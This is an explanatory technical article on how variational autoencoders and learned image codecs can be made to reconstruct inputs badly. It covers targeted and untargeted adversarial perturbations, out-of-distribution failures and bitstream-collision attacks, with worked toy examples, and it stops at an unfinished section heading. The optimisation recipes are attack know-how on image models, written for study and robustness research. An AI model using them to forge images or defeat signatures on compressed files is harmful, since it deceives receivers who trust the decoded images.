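# Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Inputs That Variational Autoencoders Reconstruct Poorly

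## What does a variational autoencoder do, and when has it reconstructed an input poorly?

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network that compresses an input, usually an image, into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. Kingma and Welling introduced the model in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). Inputs that resemble the training data normally come back recognisable but slightly blurred. Other inputs come back badly wrong, sometimes because an attacker has altered them. *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (Tabacof, Tavares and Valle, 2016) and *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) both showed how to alter an image so that a VAE returns a different one. In other cases, the input is unaltered but unlike anything in the training data.

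These errors matter because other systems depend on faithful reconstruction. Many image generators work on compressed codes and need a decoder to turn them into pictures. Anomaly detectors for industrial inspection or medical scans treat a bad reconstruction as a sign of an unusual input. In compression, a sender transmits only the code and a receiver rebuilds the image from it. Kos and colleagues imagine a sender who passes on a picture of a kitten that the receiver decodes as a request for money.

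### Encoder, code and decoder

An ordinary autoencoder has an encoder, which maps an input to a code, and a decoder, which maps the code back to something like the input. The code is much shorter than the input, so the network cannot simply copy. Tabacof and colleagues, for example, used 20 numbers to represent a handwritten digit of 784 pixels. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that nothing in this design stops the codes of the training data from gathering in isolated clusters, and that a code from the empty space between clusters decodes to nonsense.

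In a VAE the encoder returns a probability distribution over codes where an ordinary autoencoder returns a single code. This distribution is the posterior for that input. It is usually a Gaussian, so the encoder has to output two numbers for each dimension of the code, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The VAE then draws a code z at random from the posterior:

$$z = \mu(x) + \sigma(x) \odot \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

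where x is the input, ε is random noise and ⊙ multiplies dimension by dimension. Writing the draw in this way keeps the randomness outside the network, so that training can adjust μ and σ by ordinary gradient methods. The decoder turns z into the output, written g(z) here. Strictly speaking the decoder also defines a distribution, this time over images, and by convention its mean serves as the reconstruction.

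The last part of the model is the prior, a fixed distribution over codes, usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension. To produce a new image, one draws a code from the prior and decodes it.

### The training objective

Ideally one would train the model to make the training data as probable as possible. That probability is a sum over every code that could have produced an input, and for neural networks nobody can compute it directly. Kingma and Welling therefore maximise a quantity that never exceeds its logarithm, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

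$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

Here q(z|x) is the posterior, p(z) is the prior, p(x|z) is the probability the decoder gives to x given z, and 𝔼 is an average over draws of z. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise.

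The average on the left is the reconstruction term. With a Gaussian decoder that has a fixed noise level s, it comes down to squared error:

$$\log p(x|z) = \text{constant} - \frac{1}{2s^2}\,\lVert x - g(z)\rVert^2$$

The closer the output is to the input, the higher this term. The KL term also has a simple form when posterior and prior are both Gaussian:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j\left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log\sigma_j^2\right)$$

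A dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing to the sum. One with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 adds about 3.8, and increasing that standard deviation to 0.5 reduces this to about 2.3.

The reconstruction and KL terms work against each other. Reconstruction is easiest when each input has a narrow posterior well away from all the others, but the KL term is smallest when every input has the same posterior, in which case the code carries no information. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) reports that training can get stuck in this state early on, which is why some practitioners phase in the KL term gradually.

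### Ordinary blur

Even a well-trained VAE reconstructs ordinary inputs imperfectly, usually with some blur. *Towards Deeper Understanding of Variational Autoencoding Models* (2017) attributes this blur to the encoder, which maps different inputs to the same code. For example, two images might share a code and differ only in one pixel, which is black (0) in one and white (1) in the other. If the decoder outputs c for that pixel, the squared errors are c² and (1 − c)², and their sum is smallest at c = ½. The decoder therefore outputs grey, although the pixel is grey in neither image. For the same reason, a sharp edge becomes a soft ramp when the code does not record its exact position.

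The KL term makes this sharing of codes worse. It penalizes means far from 0 and standard deviations far from 1, so the posteriors of similar inputs overlap and any one code has to represent several inputs. *AVAE* (2020) describes the term as an information bottleneck for this reason. Squared error also penalizes the resulting blur only lightly. Bredell, Flouris and colleagues (2023), in *Explicitly Minimizing the Blur Error of Variational Autoencoders*, note that the power in natural images falls roughly as the inverse square of spatial frequency. Blur removes mostly fine detail, which holds little of the power, so a blurred image has a fairly low squared error.

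There is some dispute about how far the VAE objective itself causes blur. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* attributes blur to the direction of a KL divergence. Maximising the ELBO heavily penalises a model that gives no probability to real data, but only slightly penalises one that spreads probability over unrealistic images. *Towards Deeper Understanding of Variational Autoencoding Models* rejects the related claim that maximum likelihood causes blur and attributes it to the Gaussian decoder, which cannot represent the varied inputs that share one code. For reconstructions, as opposed to newly generated images, averaging over those inputs seems sufficient to explain blur, since it requires only a lossy code and squared error. Blur in reconstructions and blur in generated images do not always occur together. *Beta-Sigma VAE* (2024) describes one model that reconstructs fairly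 clearly but generates blurry images, and another whose reconstructions are blurred but no worse than its generated images.

A VAE's reconstruction error on a familiar input is small but rarely zero, so it makes sense to call an input poorly reconstructed only when its error is large compared with the same VAE's errors on ordinary inputs.

### Two comparisons

The reconstruction error of an input x is the distance between x and the VAE's output, g(z). Many papers use the mean squared error, which averages the squared differences over all pixels. The examples below use straight-line distance, ‖x − g(z)‖.

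Adding a perturbation δ to an input x gives an altered input, x + δ. The reconstruction error of x + δ compares the VAE's output with the altered input. The output shift is the distance between that output and the VAE's reconstruction of x. It measures how far the perturbation moved the output, regardless of how well the VAE reconstructed x.

The damage from an attack can be measured as the distance from the attacked reconstruction to either the original datapoint or the clean reconstruction, which is the VAE's output for the unperturbed input. Papers do not always keep these two measures separate. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who maximises the distance to the original datapoint, but its formula uses the distance to the clean reconstruction. *Certifiably Robust Variational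 Autoencoders* (Barrett, Camuto and colleagues, 2021) defines the same attack using the distance between two reconstructions. The two measures nearly agree if the VAE reconstructs x almost perfectly. If the clean reconstruction is already blurred, the distance to the original datapoint counts that blur as damage, while the distance between reconstructions does not.

For an unfamiliar input that nobody has altered there is no clean reconstruction to compare with, and only the reconstruction error is available.

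Random sampling complicates both measures, because the same input gives a slightly different output on each run. Tabacof and colleagues drew 100 samples per data point and reported the average. Camuto and colleagues use the output decoded from the posterior mean, with no noise, as their clean reference. Neither measure has a natural cut-off. Barrett and colleagues point out that almost any change to the input changes the output at least slightly, so a poor reconstruction is always a matter of degree.

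### A toy autoencoder and four kinds of input

A small example makes these distinctions concrete. Inputs are points (x₁, x₂) in the plane. The training data all lie on the first axis, within a few units of the origin, so x₂ is always 0. The encoder computes a one-number code, and the decoder puts that number back on the axis:

$$z = x_1 + 5x_2, \qquad g(z) = (z, 0)$$

This toy autoencoder was made by hand for illustration, not trained. It also leaves out the random draw and the KL term. *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) notes that a VAE without them is a classical autoencoder, so the toy can show how the mapping causes errors but not how noise affects them.

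The weight of 5 on x₂ is arbitrary, since x₂ is 0 throughout the training data and any other weight would reconstruct that data just as exactly. But choosing 5 exaggerates the effect. If the data had even a little scatter off the axis, a linear autoencoder trained to its optimum would give x₂ no weight, because such a network encodes only the main directions of variation in its data, a result from older work that Bouman and Heskes (2025) recall in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*.

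Four inputs behave as follows.

| Input | Code z | Output | Reconstruction error | Kind of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) | 0 | ordinary |
| (2, 0.2) | 3 | (3, 0) | about 1.02 | adversarial |
| (100, 0) | 100 | (100, 0) | 0 | out-of-distribution, reconstructed well |
| (2, 3) | 17 | (17, 0) | about 15.3 | out-of-distribution, reconstructed badly |

The point (2, 0) lies among the training data and comes back exactly. In a real VAE it would come back with some blur.

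The point (2, 0.2) is an adversarial input, meaning that somebody has deliberately changed it slightly to make the output change greatly. The perturbation of size 0.2 moves the output from (2, 0) to (3, 0), a shift of 1, which is five times the perturbation. The same perturbation along the first axis would have moved the output by only 0.2, so the direction of the change matters as much as its size. Finding the damaging direction in a network with thousands of inputs takes a search.

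The point (100, 0) is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it is of a kind the training data did not contain. It is more than 90 units from the nearest training point, yet the toy returns it without any error. Bouman and Heskes prove that a linear autoencoder trained to its optimum perfectly reconstructs some points arbitrarily far from the data. In their two-dimensional example, the data lie on the diagonal, and a distant point (c, c) comes back unchanged. They also found the effect in a nonlinear network trained on images of the digits 4, 5 and 7. They decoded a code from outside the region that the digits occupied and got an image that resembled none of the three. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, against 8.47 for the best-reconstructed training digit. Their networks were plain autoencoders, not VAEs, and the problem appeared only with some random seeds and choices of digits. The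 results still rule out the assumption, on which anomaly detectors rely, that an unfamiliar input must reconstruct badly.

The point (2, 3) is also OOD, and the toy reconstructs it badly. Every output of the toy lies on the first axis, so the 3 in the second coordinate is lost and the error is at least 3. The actual error is about five times that, because the encoder mixes x₂ into the code and the decoder places the output at (17, 0).

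Output shift and reconstruction error can also disagree widely in the toy. Changing the input from (2, 0) to (1, 0.2) leaves the code at 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2 and the output at (2, 0), so the output shift is 0. But the altered input is about 1.02 away from its reconstruction, so its reconstruction error is as large as that of the adversarial input in the table. The opposite happens with the input (2, 0.2), whose clean reconstruction is (3, 0). Removing the 0.2 moves the output by 1, which looks like damage if measured by output shift, but the reconstruction error falls from 1.02 to 0.

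The difference between (2, 0.2) and (2, 3) is less clear than it appears in the table. Moving from (2, 0) to (2, 3) changes the input by 3 and the output by 15, which is again a factor of five, so the two failures differ only in the size of the change. Kos and colleagues require an adversarial input to remain recognisable to a person as a member of its original class, which excludes random noise and nonsense pictures, however badly a model handles them. Points in the plane have no appearance, so in the toy example the boundary between adversarial and OOD inputs is a matter of choice. The boundary is easier to see with photographs but still not sharp, since a perturbation large enough to change the output completely may also be large enough for a person to notice.

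## How is an input built that reconstructs as a different, chosen image?

A targeted attack starts with an original image and a target image. The attacker looks for a small change to the original that makes the VAE reconstruct it as something close to the target. To search for this change, the attacker uses the same gradient methods that trained the network.

### The sender and the receiver

Kos and colleagues use their example of the kitten and the request for money to explain what an attacker could gain. The sender and the receiver share a VAE and exchange only codes. The attacker has a copy of the VAE but cannot change the data sent between them, so the attacker puts an altered picture of a kitten on a web page. The sender likes the picture, encodes it and sends the code, which the receiver's decoder turns into the request for money. The sender sees only the kitten and the receiver sees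 only the request, so neither has any reason to suspect that the other saw a different image.

The sender and receiver can also be the same person, who compresses images for storage and opens them later. A surveillance system that compresses its video before analysing it would have the same weakness. Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, adapt the scenario to a contract that becomes a different contract when it is transmitted.

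The attacker needs the VAE's weights and at least one example of the kind of image the receiver should see, but not the training data. The VAE must also be able to reconstruct that kind of image, because the attack can only produce images that the decoder can generate.

### The search, step by step

The attacker takes a trained VAE and leaves its weights alone. In training, the images are fixed and the weights change. In an attack, the weights are fixed and one image changes. If x is the original, x_t the target and δ the perturbation, the attacker solves

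$$\min_{\delta}\; \ell(x+\delta,\, x_t) + C\,\lVert\delta\rVert \qquad \text{subject to}\quad 0 \le x+\delta \le 1$$

where ℓ is a loss that measures how far the VAE is from returning the target, and C is a constant that the attacker sets. The term C‖δ‖ penalises large changes to the original. The condition on the right keeps every pixel between black (0) and white (1), since an image file cannot hold a pixel darker than black. Tabacof and colleagues wrote the attack on autoencoders in this form, and most later work keeps it with small variations.

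The search begins with δ at or near zero. At each step, the attacker runs x + δ through the network, computes the total and its gradient with respect to each pixel, and moves δ slightly in the direction that lowers the total. Kos and colleagues took 1,000 such steps with Adam, an optimiser commonly used to train networks. They got much worse results with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues used L-BFGS-B, an optimiser that keeps each variable between set limits, so the pixels stay in their valid range.

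The toy autoencoder shows what the search does. Suppose the attacker wants the input (2, 0) to reconstruct as (−1, 0). The encoder computes z = x₁ + 5x₂, so the code has to fall from 2 to −1, and the perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) has to satisfy

$$\delta_1 + 5\delta_2 = -3$$

Many perturbations do. The shortest one points along (1, 5), the direction in which the code changes fastest, and its length is

$$\lVert\delta\rVert = \frac{3}{\sqrt{1^2+5^2}} = \frac{3}{\sqrt{26}} \approx 0.59$$

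This perturbation is about (−0.12, −0.58), which has length 0.59. The altered input (1.88, −0.58) has the code −1, which the decoder maps to (−1, 0). The original and the target are 3 apart, so the attacker has moved the output about five times as far as the input.

Gradient descent finds the same answer without solving the equation directly. The loss is the squared gap between the current code and −1, so the gradient at the start is 2 × 3 × (1, 5) = (6, 30). A step of 0.01 times the gradient gives δ = (−0.06, −0.30) and moves the code from 2 to 0.44. The next two steps move it to −0.31 and −0.67, each closing about half of the remaining gap. The encoder of a real VAE is not linear, so the best direction changes as the input changes, and attackers therefore take hundreds of steps.

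The analysis so far has left out the penalty. Its effect is easiest to calculate when the loss and the penalty both use squared distances. With that choice, the toy example gives the following results.

| C | Size of the perturbation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.59 | (−1, 0) |
| 1 | 0.57 | (−0.89, 0) |
| 26 | 0.29 | (0.5, 0) |
| 100 | 0.12 | (1.38, 0) |

A larger C hides the change better but leaves the output further from the target. An attacker on a classifier can pick the largest C that still gives the wrong label, but an autoencoder returns a whole image, so there is no such threshold. Tabacof and colleagues therefore ran each attack with 100 values of C, from 2⁻²⁰ to 2²⁰, and examined the results across the whole range. They had also tried a strict limit that kept the change imperceptible, but the reconstructions stayed too unlike the target. *Diagnosing Vulnerability of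 Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* (Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak, 2021) drops the penalty and requires ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 instead.

The pixel limits can force the attacker to use a much larger perturbation. If the second coordinate of the toy example could not go below −0.1, it would contribute only −0.5, and the other −2.5 would have to come from the first coordinate. The perturbation would then have size 2.50 instead of 0.59. Similarly, in pictures of handwritten digits, most of the background is already at 0, so the attacker can only brighten it.

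### Three losses

The loss ℓ can compare images, codes or class labels.

The most obvious choice compares images. The output loss is

$$\ell_{\text{output}} = \lVert g(z_a) - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2$$

where z_a is the code of the altered input x + δ, g is the decoder and x̂_t is the VAE's own reconstruction of the target. Kos and colleagues use a version based on the ELBO. They keep the KL term and replace the reconstruction term with a comparison between the output for the altered input and x̂_t. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues compare the output with the target image itself. The choice matters when the VAE reconstructs the target badly. In the toy, the point (−1, 2) has the code 9 and comes back as (9, 0). An attacker who aims at the reconstruction of that point ends at (9, 0), while one who aims at the point itself ends at (−1, 0), the nearest output that the decoder can produce.

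The latent loss compares codes. The decoder receives nothing except the code, so an altered input with the same code as the target must also have the same output. Kos and colleagues use the straight-line distance between the two codes:

$$\ell_{\text{latent}} = \lVert \mu(x+\delta) - \mu(x_t) \rVert$$

For a VAE one can also compare the whole posteriors, including their standard deviations. Tabacof and colleagues found that straight-line distance was good enough for ordinary autoencoders but that the KL divergence between posteriors worked better for VAEs. When both are Gaussian with independent dimensions, it is

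$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12\sum_j\left(\frac{(\mu_{a,j}-\mu_{t,j})^2}{\sigma_{t,j}^2} + \frac{\sigma_{a,j}^2}{\sigma_{t,j}^2} - 1 - \log\frac{\sigma_{a,j}^2}{\sigma_{t,j}^2}\right)$$

where the subscript a marks the altered input and t the target. The division by σ_t² makes a gap between the means count in proportion to how precisely the encoder places the target. If the means differ by 0.5 in one dimension and both standard deviations are 0.1, that dimension adds 12.5 to the loss. With standard deviations of 0.5 it adds 0.5. The search therefore spends its effort on the dimensions that the VAE encodes most precisely, which are normally the ones that matter most to the reconstruction. Kuzina and colleagues average the divergence taken in both directions, because KL(a‖t) and KL(t‖a) generally differ.

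The target code does not have to come from a real image. Kos and colleagues also averaged the codes of many images of one class and used the average as the target. An attacker who wants a digit with thin strokes but has no such image can mix the codes of thicker and thinner digits until the average decodes to the right thickness. Targeting an average worked about as well as targeting the code of a single image.

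The classifier loss uses labels. The attacker freezes the VAE, trains a small classifier c that predicts an image's class from its code, and then searches for an input whose code gets the target label y:

$$\ell_{\text{class}} = -\log c_y\big(\mu(x+\delta)\big)$$

This turns the problem into an ordinary attack on a classifier, for which many methods already exist. The weakness is that a label carries much less information than an image. Suppose a classifier in the toy example separates negative codes from positive ones, and the attacker wants the label "negative". A perturbation of 0.39 moves the code just below 0, which changes the label, but the output is then close to (0, 0) and still 1 away from (−1, 0). A code of −50 also gets the label "negative", probably with more confidence, although no training point lies near it.

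### Results on digits, house numbers and faces

Tabacof and colleagues first tried the output loss, but minimising the distance between the output and the target only blurred the reconstruction. They turned to the posterior because the code is the narrowest point of the network and so the most convenient one to attack. Using the KL loss, they attacked 25 random pairs of images from each of two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). Small distortions left the reconstructions almost unchanged, and only heavy distortions brought them very close to the target. By adjusting C by hand, they could find cases in between, where the altered image still looked like the original and the output approached the target.

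Kos and colleagues, working at about the same time, got the output attack to work. They suspected that it was similar to the one Tabacof and colleagues gave up on, but the earlier paper does not give enough detail to be sure. They used all three losses on MNIST and SVHN, and reported the mean length of the perturbation and the time needed to generate 1,000 adversarial inputs.

| Loss | MNIST: mean distortion | MNIST: seconds | SVHN: mean distortion | SVHN: seconds |
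|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.36 | 277 | 1.77 | 274 |
| Output | 3.68 | 734 | 2.36 | 895 |
| Latent | 2.96 | 236 | 2.80 | 242 |

The output attack takes roughly three times as long because every step runs the decoder as well as the encoder. The distortions on MNIST have a length of 2.96, which spread over 784 pixels is a typical change of 0.105 per pixel, about a tenth of the way from black to white. But random noise of the same size barely changed the reconstructions, so the damage came from the direction of the change.

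All these figures come from a VAE-GAN, a VAE whose decoder learns from a second network trained to distinguish the decoder's outputs from real images. Kos and colleagues also attacked plain VAEs but showed mainly the VAE-GAN results because its reconstructions were much better. They decoded the posterior mean instead of a sample, but most of the attacks still succeeded in a separate check with sampling.

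On MNIST, the classifier attack failed in the way the toy example suggests. The classifier was 98% accurate on ordinary digits and gave nearly every altered image the target label, but many of the images did not reconstruct as the target digit. Those aimed at 4 mostly reconstructed as something like a 5. Kos and colleagues attribute this to the classifier, which sometimes gives confident labels to codes far from any it was trained on. The decoder cannot produce a plausible image from such a code.

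They judged the output and latent attacks about equally good on MNIST, but the evidence for a tie is weak. They give success rates for both attacks on all 90 pairs of different digits, and a table for one attack matches a table for the other to the second decimal place in every cell. Two different losses are very unlikely to produce identical results, so one table may be a copy of the other. Their other tables for the output attack give different figures.

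On SVHN, when the target was a 0, about 85 of 100 latent attacks gave a convincing zero, against about 5 of 100 output attacks. No tested setting of the penalty made the classifier attack work, so its low distortion of 1.77 comes from a failed attack. The latent attack had the largest distortion of the three, and some of its inputs looked visibly closer to the target. Of 12 altered images examined, 11 reconstructed as 0, but 2 of the 12 already looked like zeros and 2 more were ambiguous. In the remaining images, a sender would still recognise the original digit, as in the kitten example.

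On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, most of the latent attacks reproduced the target face well, with a mean distortion of 9.78, but the output attack gave better results, with a distortion of 8.98. The latent attack was therefore best on SVHN, level with the output attack on MNIST at similar distortion, and second best on faces. These results don't support the conclusion of Kos and colleagues that the latent attack consistently gives the best results, though it was always faster. The distortions are also only roughly comparable, since each attack had its own penalty weight and the three losses are on different scales.

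The two groups disagree less than it first seems, because the output attack by Kos and colleagues also failed on SVHN. The blurring may occur because a pixel-by-pixel loss drops sharply even when the output moves only partway toward the target. If a pixel is 0 in the original and 1 in the target, moving the output to 0.5 cuts the squared error from 1 to 0.25, and a faint mixture of the two images can do this everywhere without turning one into the other. The latent loss does not favor a faint mixture in this way, because it doesn't compare pixels. Neither group tested this explanation.

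Two years later, Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues, including two researchers who had given up on the output attack, ran both attacks on the same image pairs. They scored each model's resistance from 0 to 100, where a lower score means the model was easier to attack. Against a VAE with fully connected layers, the latent attack was more effective on MNIST (27 against 35), the output attack was more effective on CelebA (27 against 31), and the two tied at 19 on SVHN. A convolutional VAE gave the same pattern on MNIST and CelebA, with a near tie on SVHN. Two independent studies with different models have therefore found the output attack more effective on faces. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues also concluded that no attack reproduced the target convincingly without visibly changing the input.

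### Models with many codes

The choice of loss mattered far more for DRAW, a recurrent VAE that builds its output over several steps and samples a new code at each one. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues found that with a single step, DRAW behaved much like the other models, and the latent attack was slightly better. With 16 steps, its resistance score was 95 against the latent attack and 47 against the output attack. Without its attention mechanism, which lets the network process one part of the image at a time, the scores were 75 and 26. The same model can therefore look almost immune or quite vulnerable, depending on the loss. The paper does not explain the difference. One likely cause is that a latent attack on 16 steps has to match 16 codes at once, each of which depends on the output built so far.

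Kuzina and colleagues found a way round this problem for another model with many codes, NVAE. It is a hierarchical VAE, which means that it replaces the single code by a stack of them, z₁ to z_L. The encoder determines the top code z_L from the image, and then each lower code from the image and all the codes above it:

$$q(z_1,\dots,z_L|x) = q(z_L|x)\prod_{i=1}^{L-1} q(z_i|z_{i+1},\dots,z_L,x)$$

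The decoder works down the same stack of codes. Kuzina and colleagues assumed that the lower codes hold the fine details of an image and contribute little to a successful attack, so they minimised the symmetric KL divergence over only the top few levels. They attacked a published NVAE trained on CelebA, using 45 adversarial inputs made from 15 original faces and 3 targets. The next table gives similarity as MS-SSIM, an index of how alike two images look, where 1 means identical.

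| Levels attacked | Altered input and original | Their two reconstructions | Altered input's reconstruction and target's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

The altered inputs look almost exactly like the originals, but their reconstructions differ greatly. Attacking the top two levels worked best, with the output much closer to the target's reconstruction (0.65) than to the original's (0.25). With eight levels, the output was slightly closer to the original, even though the codes moved furthest. The summed divergence between the altered and original posteriors was 803 with eight levels, up from 270 with one. This fits the assumption that the lower levels contribute little to the attack, because changing them uses search effort and alters the overall picture less.

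The index of 0.65 is still well below 1. In the examples that Kuzina and colleagues show, the attacked output copies only broad features of the target face, such as the direction it faces, the hairstyle and the smile. These results are therefore consistent with the earlier finding that autoencoders resist invisible attacks that reproduce a target exactly. They show that an invisible change can replace a face with one quite similar to the target, on a much larger model than those in the earlier studies.

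### Learned image compression

Kos and colleagues did not attack any neural compression schemes when they proposed the sender-and-receiver scenario, although promising ones already existed. Learned image codecs, which now compete with formats such as JPEG, are closely related to VAEs. A codec rounds the encoder's output to whole numbers and packs them into a string of bits for the decoder. Its training objective adds the expected number of bits to a weighted reconstruction error, much as the ELBO balances the KL term against reconstruction.

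Chen and Ma (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Image Compression*, applied the output loss to such codecs. While the perturbation exceeds a threshold, their search only shrinks it. Once the perturbation is below the threshold, the search only reduces the distance between the output and the target's reconstruction. On MNIST digits, the attacked output looked closer to the target than to the input. They warn that matching all the pixels of a target works for small images but not easily for a large photograph with many objects. For street scenes, they therefore attacked only the number plates of cars and penalised changes to the rest of the picture. This changed the numbers on a plate towards the ones they had chosen. Allowing a little perturbation in the background helped, because each part of the decoder's output depends on a patch of the input that is wider than the part itself. *Control Your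 View* (2026), a paper on replacing the whole content of high-resolution images in learned codecs, likewise describes that goal as highly challenging for the basic attack methods of earlier work.

Rounding the codes can make the attack easier. If the toy rounded its codes to whole numbers, any code between −1.5 and −0.5 would become −1. The attacker in the earlier example could then stop at −0.5, which would reduce the perturbation from 0.59 to 0.49, and the output would match the target's exactly. *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations* (Madden, Dorje and Li, 2025) applies this idea to real codecs by searching for an image that looks different from the target but compresses to an identical string of bits. A receiver cannot tell the two images apart, and a digital signature computed from the compressed file would be valid for both.

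Madden and colleagues minimise the distance between the unrounded codes, which makes this a latent attack. Standard methods mostly failed, either never getting close enough for the bits to agree or turning the original into a copy of the target. This is because each patch of these codecs' output depends mainly on the same patch of the input, so an unrestricted search replaces the original with the target. Madden and colleagues therefore masked the gradient so that only some of the pixels could change. The best mask allowed changes to every pixel in every third row. They set no limit on distortion and stopped at the first exact match.

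Against two codecs of a simple design, this attack succeeded on every image at the three lowest quality settings and on none from the fifth setting upwards. Against a more elaborate codec, which also transmits information about the spread of its code values, it succeeded on at most a third of the images, and only at the two lowest settings. It never succeeded against JPEG. The same paper found that the learned codecs compress better than JPEG only below the fifth setting, so they are vulnerable at the settings where they are useful.

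The resulting images look like noisy versions of the original, and a careful sender might well notice the noise. In the simple codecs at the lowest setting, successful collisions were on average 0.53 to 0.68 from the original and 0.71 to 0.90 from the target, on the same per-pixel scale. The attack also produced no collisions until Madden and colleagues turned off a setting that made the graphics processor calculate with reduced precision.

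All of these attacks assume that the attacker has the codec's weights. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026), a survey, notes that perturbations built on a substitute model may transfer to codecs the attacker has never seen. Whether exact collisions transfer depends on how similar the two codecs are. Madden and colleagues found that 90 to 97% of their images also collided on the other codec of the same simple design, but none collided on the more elaborate one.

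## How are inputs found that spoil the reconstruction without a chosen target?

An untargeted attack searches for a small perturbation to an image that makes the VAE's output as wrong as possible. It uses the same gradient methods as a targeted attack, but moves the output away from a reference instead of towards a chosen target. Papers use different references, and the choice affects which inputs the search finds.

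### Three versions of the maximum damage attack

The maximum damage attack, which Camuto and colleagues introduced, can measure damage from the original datapoint or from the clean reconstruction, the version that Barrett and colleagues use. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Variational Autoencoders across Intersectional Subgroups*, use the same name for an attack that compares codes and never runs the decoder. With z for the code of the original x and z_a for the code of the altered input, the three objectives are:

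$$\max_\delta \lVert g(z_a) - x\rVert, \qquad \max_\delta \lVert g(z_a) - g(z)\rVert, \qquad \max_\delta \lVert z_a - z\rVert$$

The toy autoencoder shows how the two output distances differ. It already reconstructs the original (2, 0.2) badly, as (3, 0). A perturbation of size 0.2 can move the code up or down by 1.02. Moving it up gives the output (4.02, 0), which is 2.03 from the original. Moving it down gives (1.98, 0), which is only 0.2 from the original and so a better reconstruction than the clean one. Only the upward move increases the distance from the original, but both moves put the output 1.02 from the clean reconstruction. An attacker who maximizes the distance from the clean reconstruction may therefore improve the reconstruction.

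The distance between codes takes less computation, but it can be large even when the output barely changes. Suppose the toy had a second code number equal to 10x₁, which the decoder did not use. Starting from (2, 0), an attacker with a budget of 0.2 would mostly change x₁, since that moves the pair of code numbers furthest, by 2.01. The output would then move by only 0.26, about a quarter of the most it could move with that budget. The KL term discourages unused code numbers, so a real VAE is unlikely to behave this badly, but its decoder can still be much more sensitive to some code numbers than to others. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues expect a large shift in the code to produce a large error in the output. They search using the code distance, then score the result by how far the reconstruction moved.

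Random sampling can inflate the measured damage. Barrett and colleagues compare outputs decoded from two separate random draws. If the toy drew its codes with a standard deviation of 0.1, two outputs for the same input would differ by about 0.11 on average even without an attack. Camuto and colleagues include the random draw only in the attacked output, so the attacker can raise the score either by moving the posterior mean or by widening the posterior until the output becomes erratic. They tested these two methods separately on 25 images per VAE, using MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Changing the mean did much more damage than changing the standard deviation, and it accounted for most of the damage when the attacker could change both.

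### Why the search needs a limit

An autoencoder has no label whose change would tell the attacker to stop, so an attacker who simply maximises damage keeps enlarging the perturbation.

A penalty on the size of the perturbation, which works well for targeted attacks, does not solve this. In the toy, the best perturbation of size ‖δ‖ moves the output by √26 ‖δ‖, or about 5.1 times its own size. With a penalty C‖δ‖, the attacker maximises

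$$\sqrt{26}\,\lVert\delta\rVert - C\lVert\delta\rVert = (5.1 - C)\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

If C is below 5.1, a larger perturbation is always better, and if C is above 5.1, the best perturbation is zero. No value of C therefore gives a small but damaging perturbation. In an image, the perturbation would stop growing once pixels reached black or white, but by then the picture might look nothing like the original.

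A targeted attack avoids this problem because its loss cannot fall below zero, so going beyond the target gains nothing. For an untargeted attack, the usual solution is a hard limit on the size of the perturbation, ‖δ‖ ≤ c. The search is then for the most damaging perturbation within that limit, which always exists. Camuto and colleagues give a formula with no limit, but they capped the perturbation's length at 10 in their experiments. Barrett and colleagues write the limit into the objective, and say that it makes comparisons between models more consistent than a penalty does.

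The limits vary widely. On a picture of 784 pixels, a length of 10 is a typical change of 0.36 per pixel, over a third of the way from black to white. Barrett and colleagues show attacks with a length of up to 3, or 0.11 per pixel, and Kuzina and colleagues allow a length of 1, or 0.04 per pixel. Other papers limit the change to each pixel separately. In the toy example, a limit of 0.2 on each coordinate would allow the perturbation (0.2, 0.2), which moves the code by 1.2 instead of 1.02. Damage figures from papers with different limits are therefore not comparable. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues point out that the limit also matters within a single experiment. A very small limit leaves some images undamaged and a very large one badly damages all of them, and in both cases the damage no longer distinguishes the images.

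With a limit in place, the search takes a gradient step, shrinks the perturbation back to the limit if it has grown too long, and repeats. It starts from a tiny random perturbation because the distance between the attacked and clean outputs is at its minimum at δ = 0, where its gradient is zero. In the toy example, the squared code distance is (δ₁ + 5δ₂)², with gradient 2(δ₁ + 5δ₂)(1, 5). From δ = (0.01, 0), adding the gradient once gives (0.03, 0.10). Adding the new gradient gives (1.09, 5.40), which the attacker shrinks to (0.04, 0.196), and the code has now moved by the full 1.02. Starting from (−0.01, 0) leads to the opposite perturbation and moves the code down instead of up.

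In the toy example, these two answers are equally good. In a real network, some starting points may lead to much weaker attacks than others. Barrett and colleagues therefore repeat the attack from several random starts and count a model as robust to perturbations of a given size only if every attempt fails.

### The Jacobian attack

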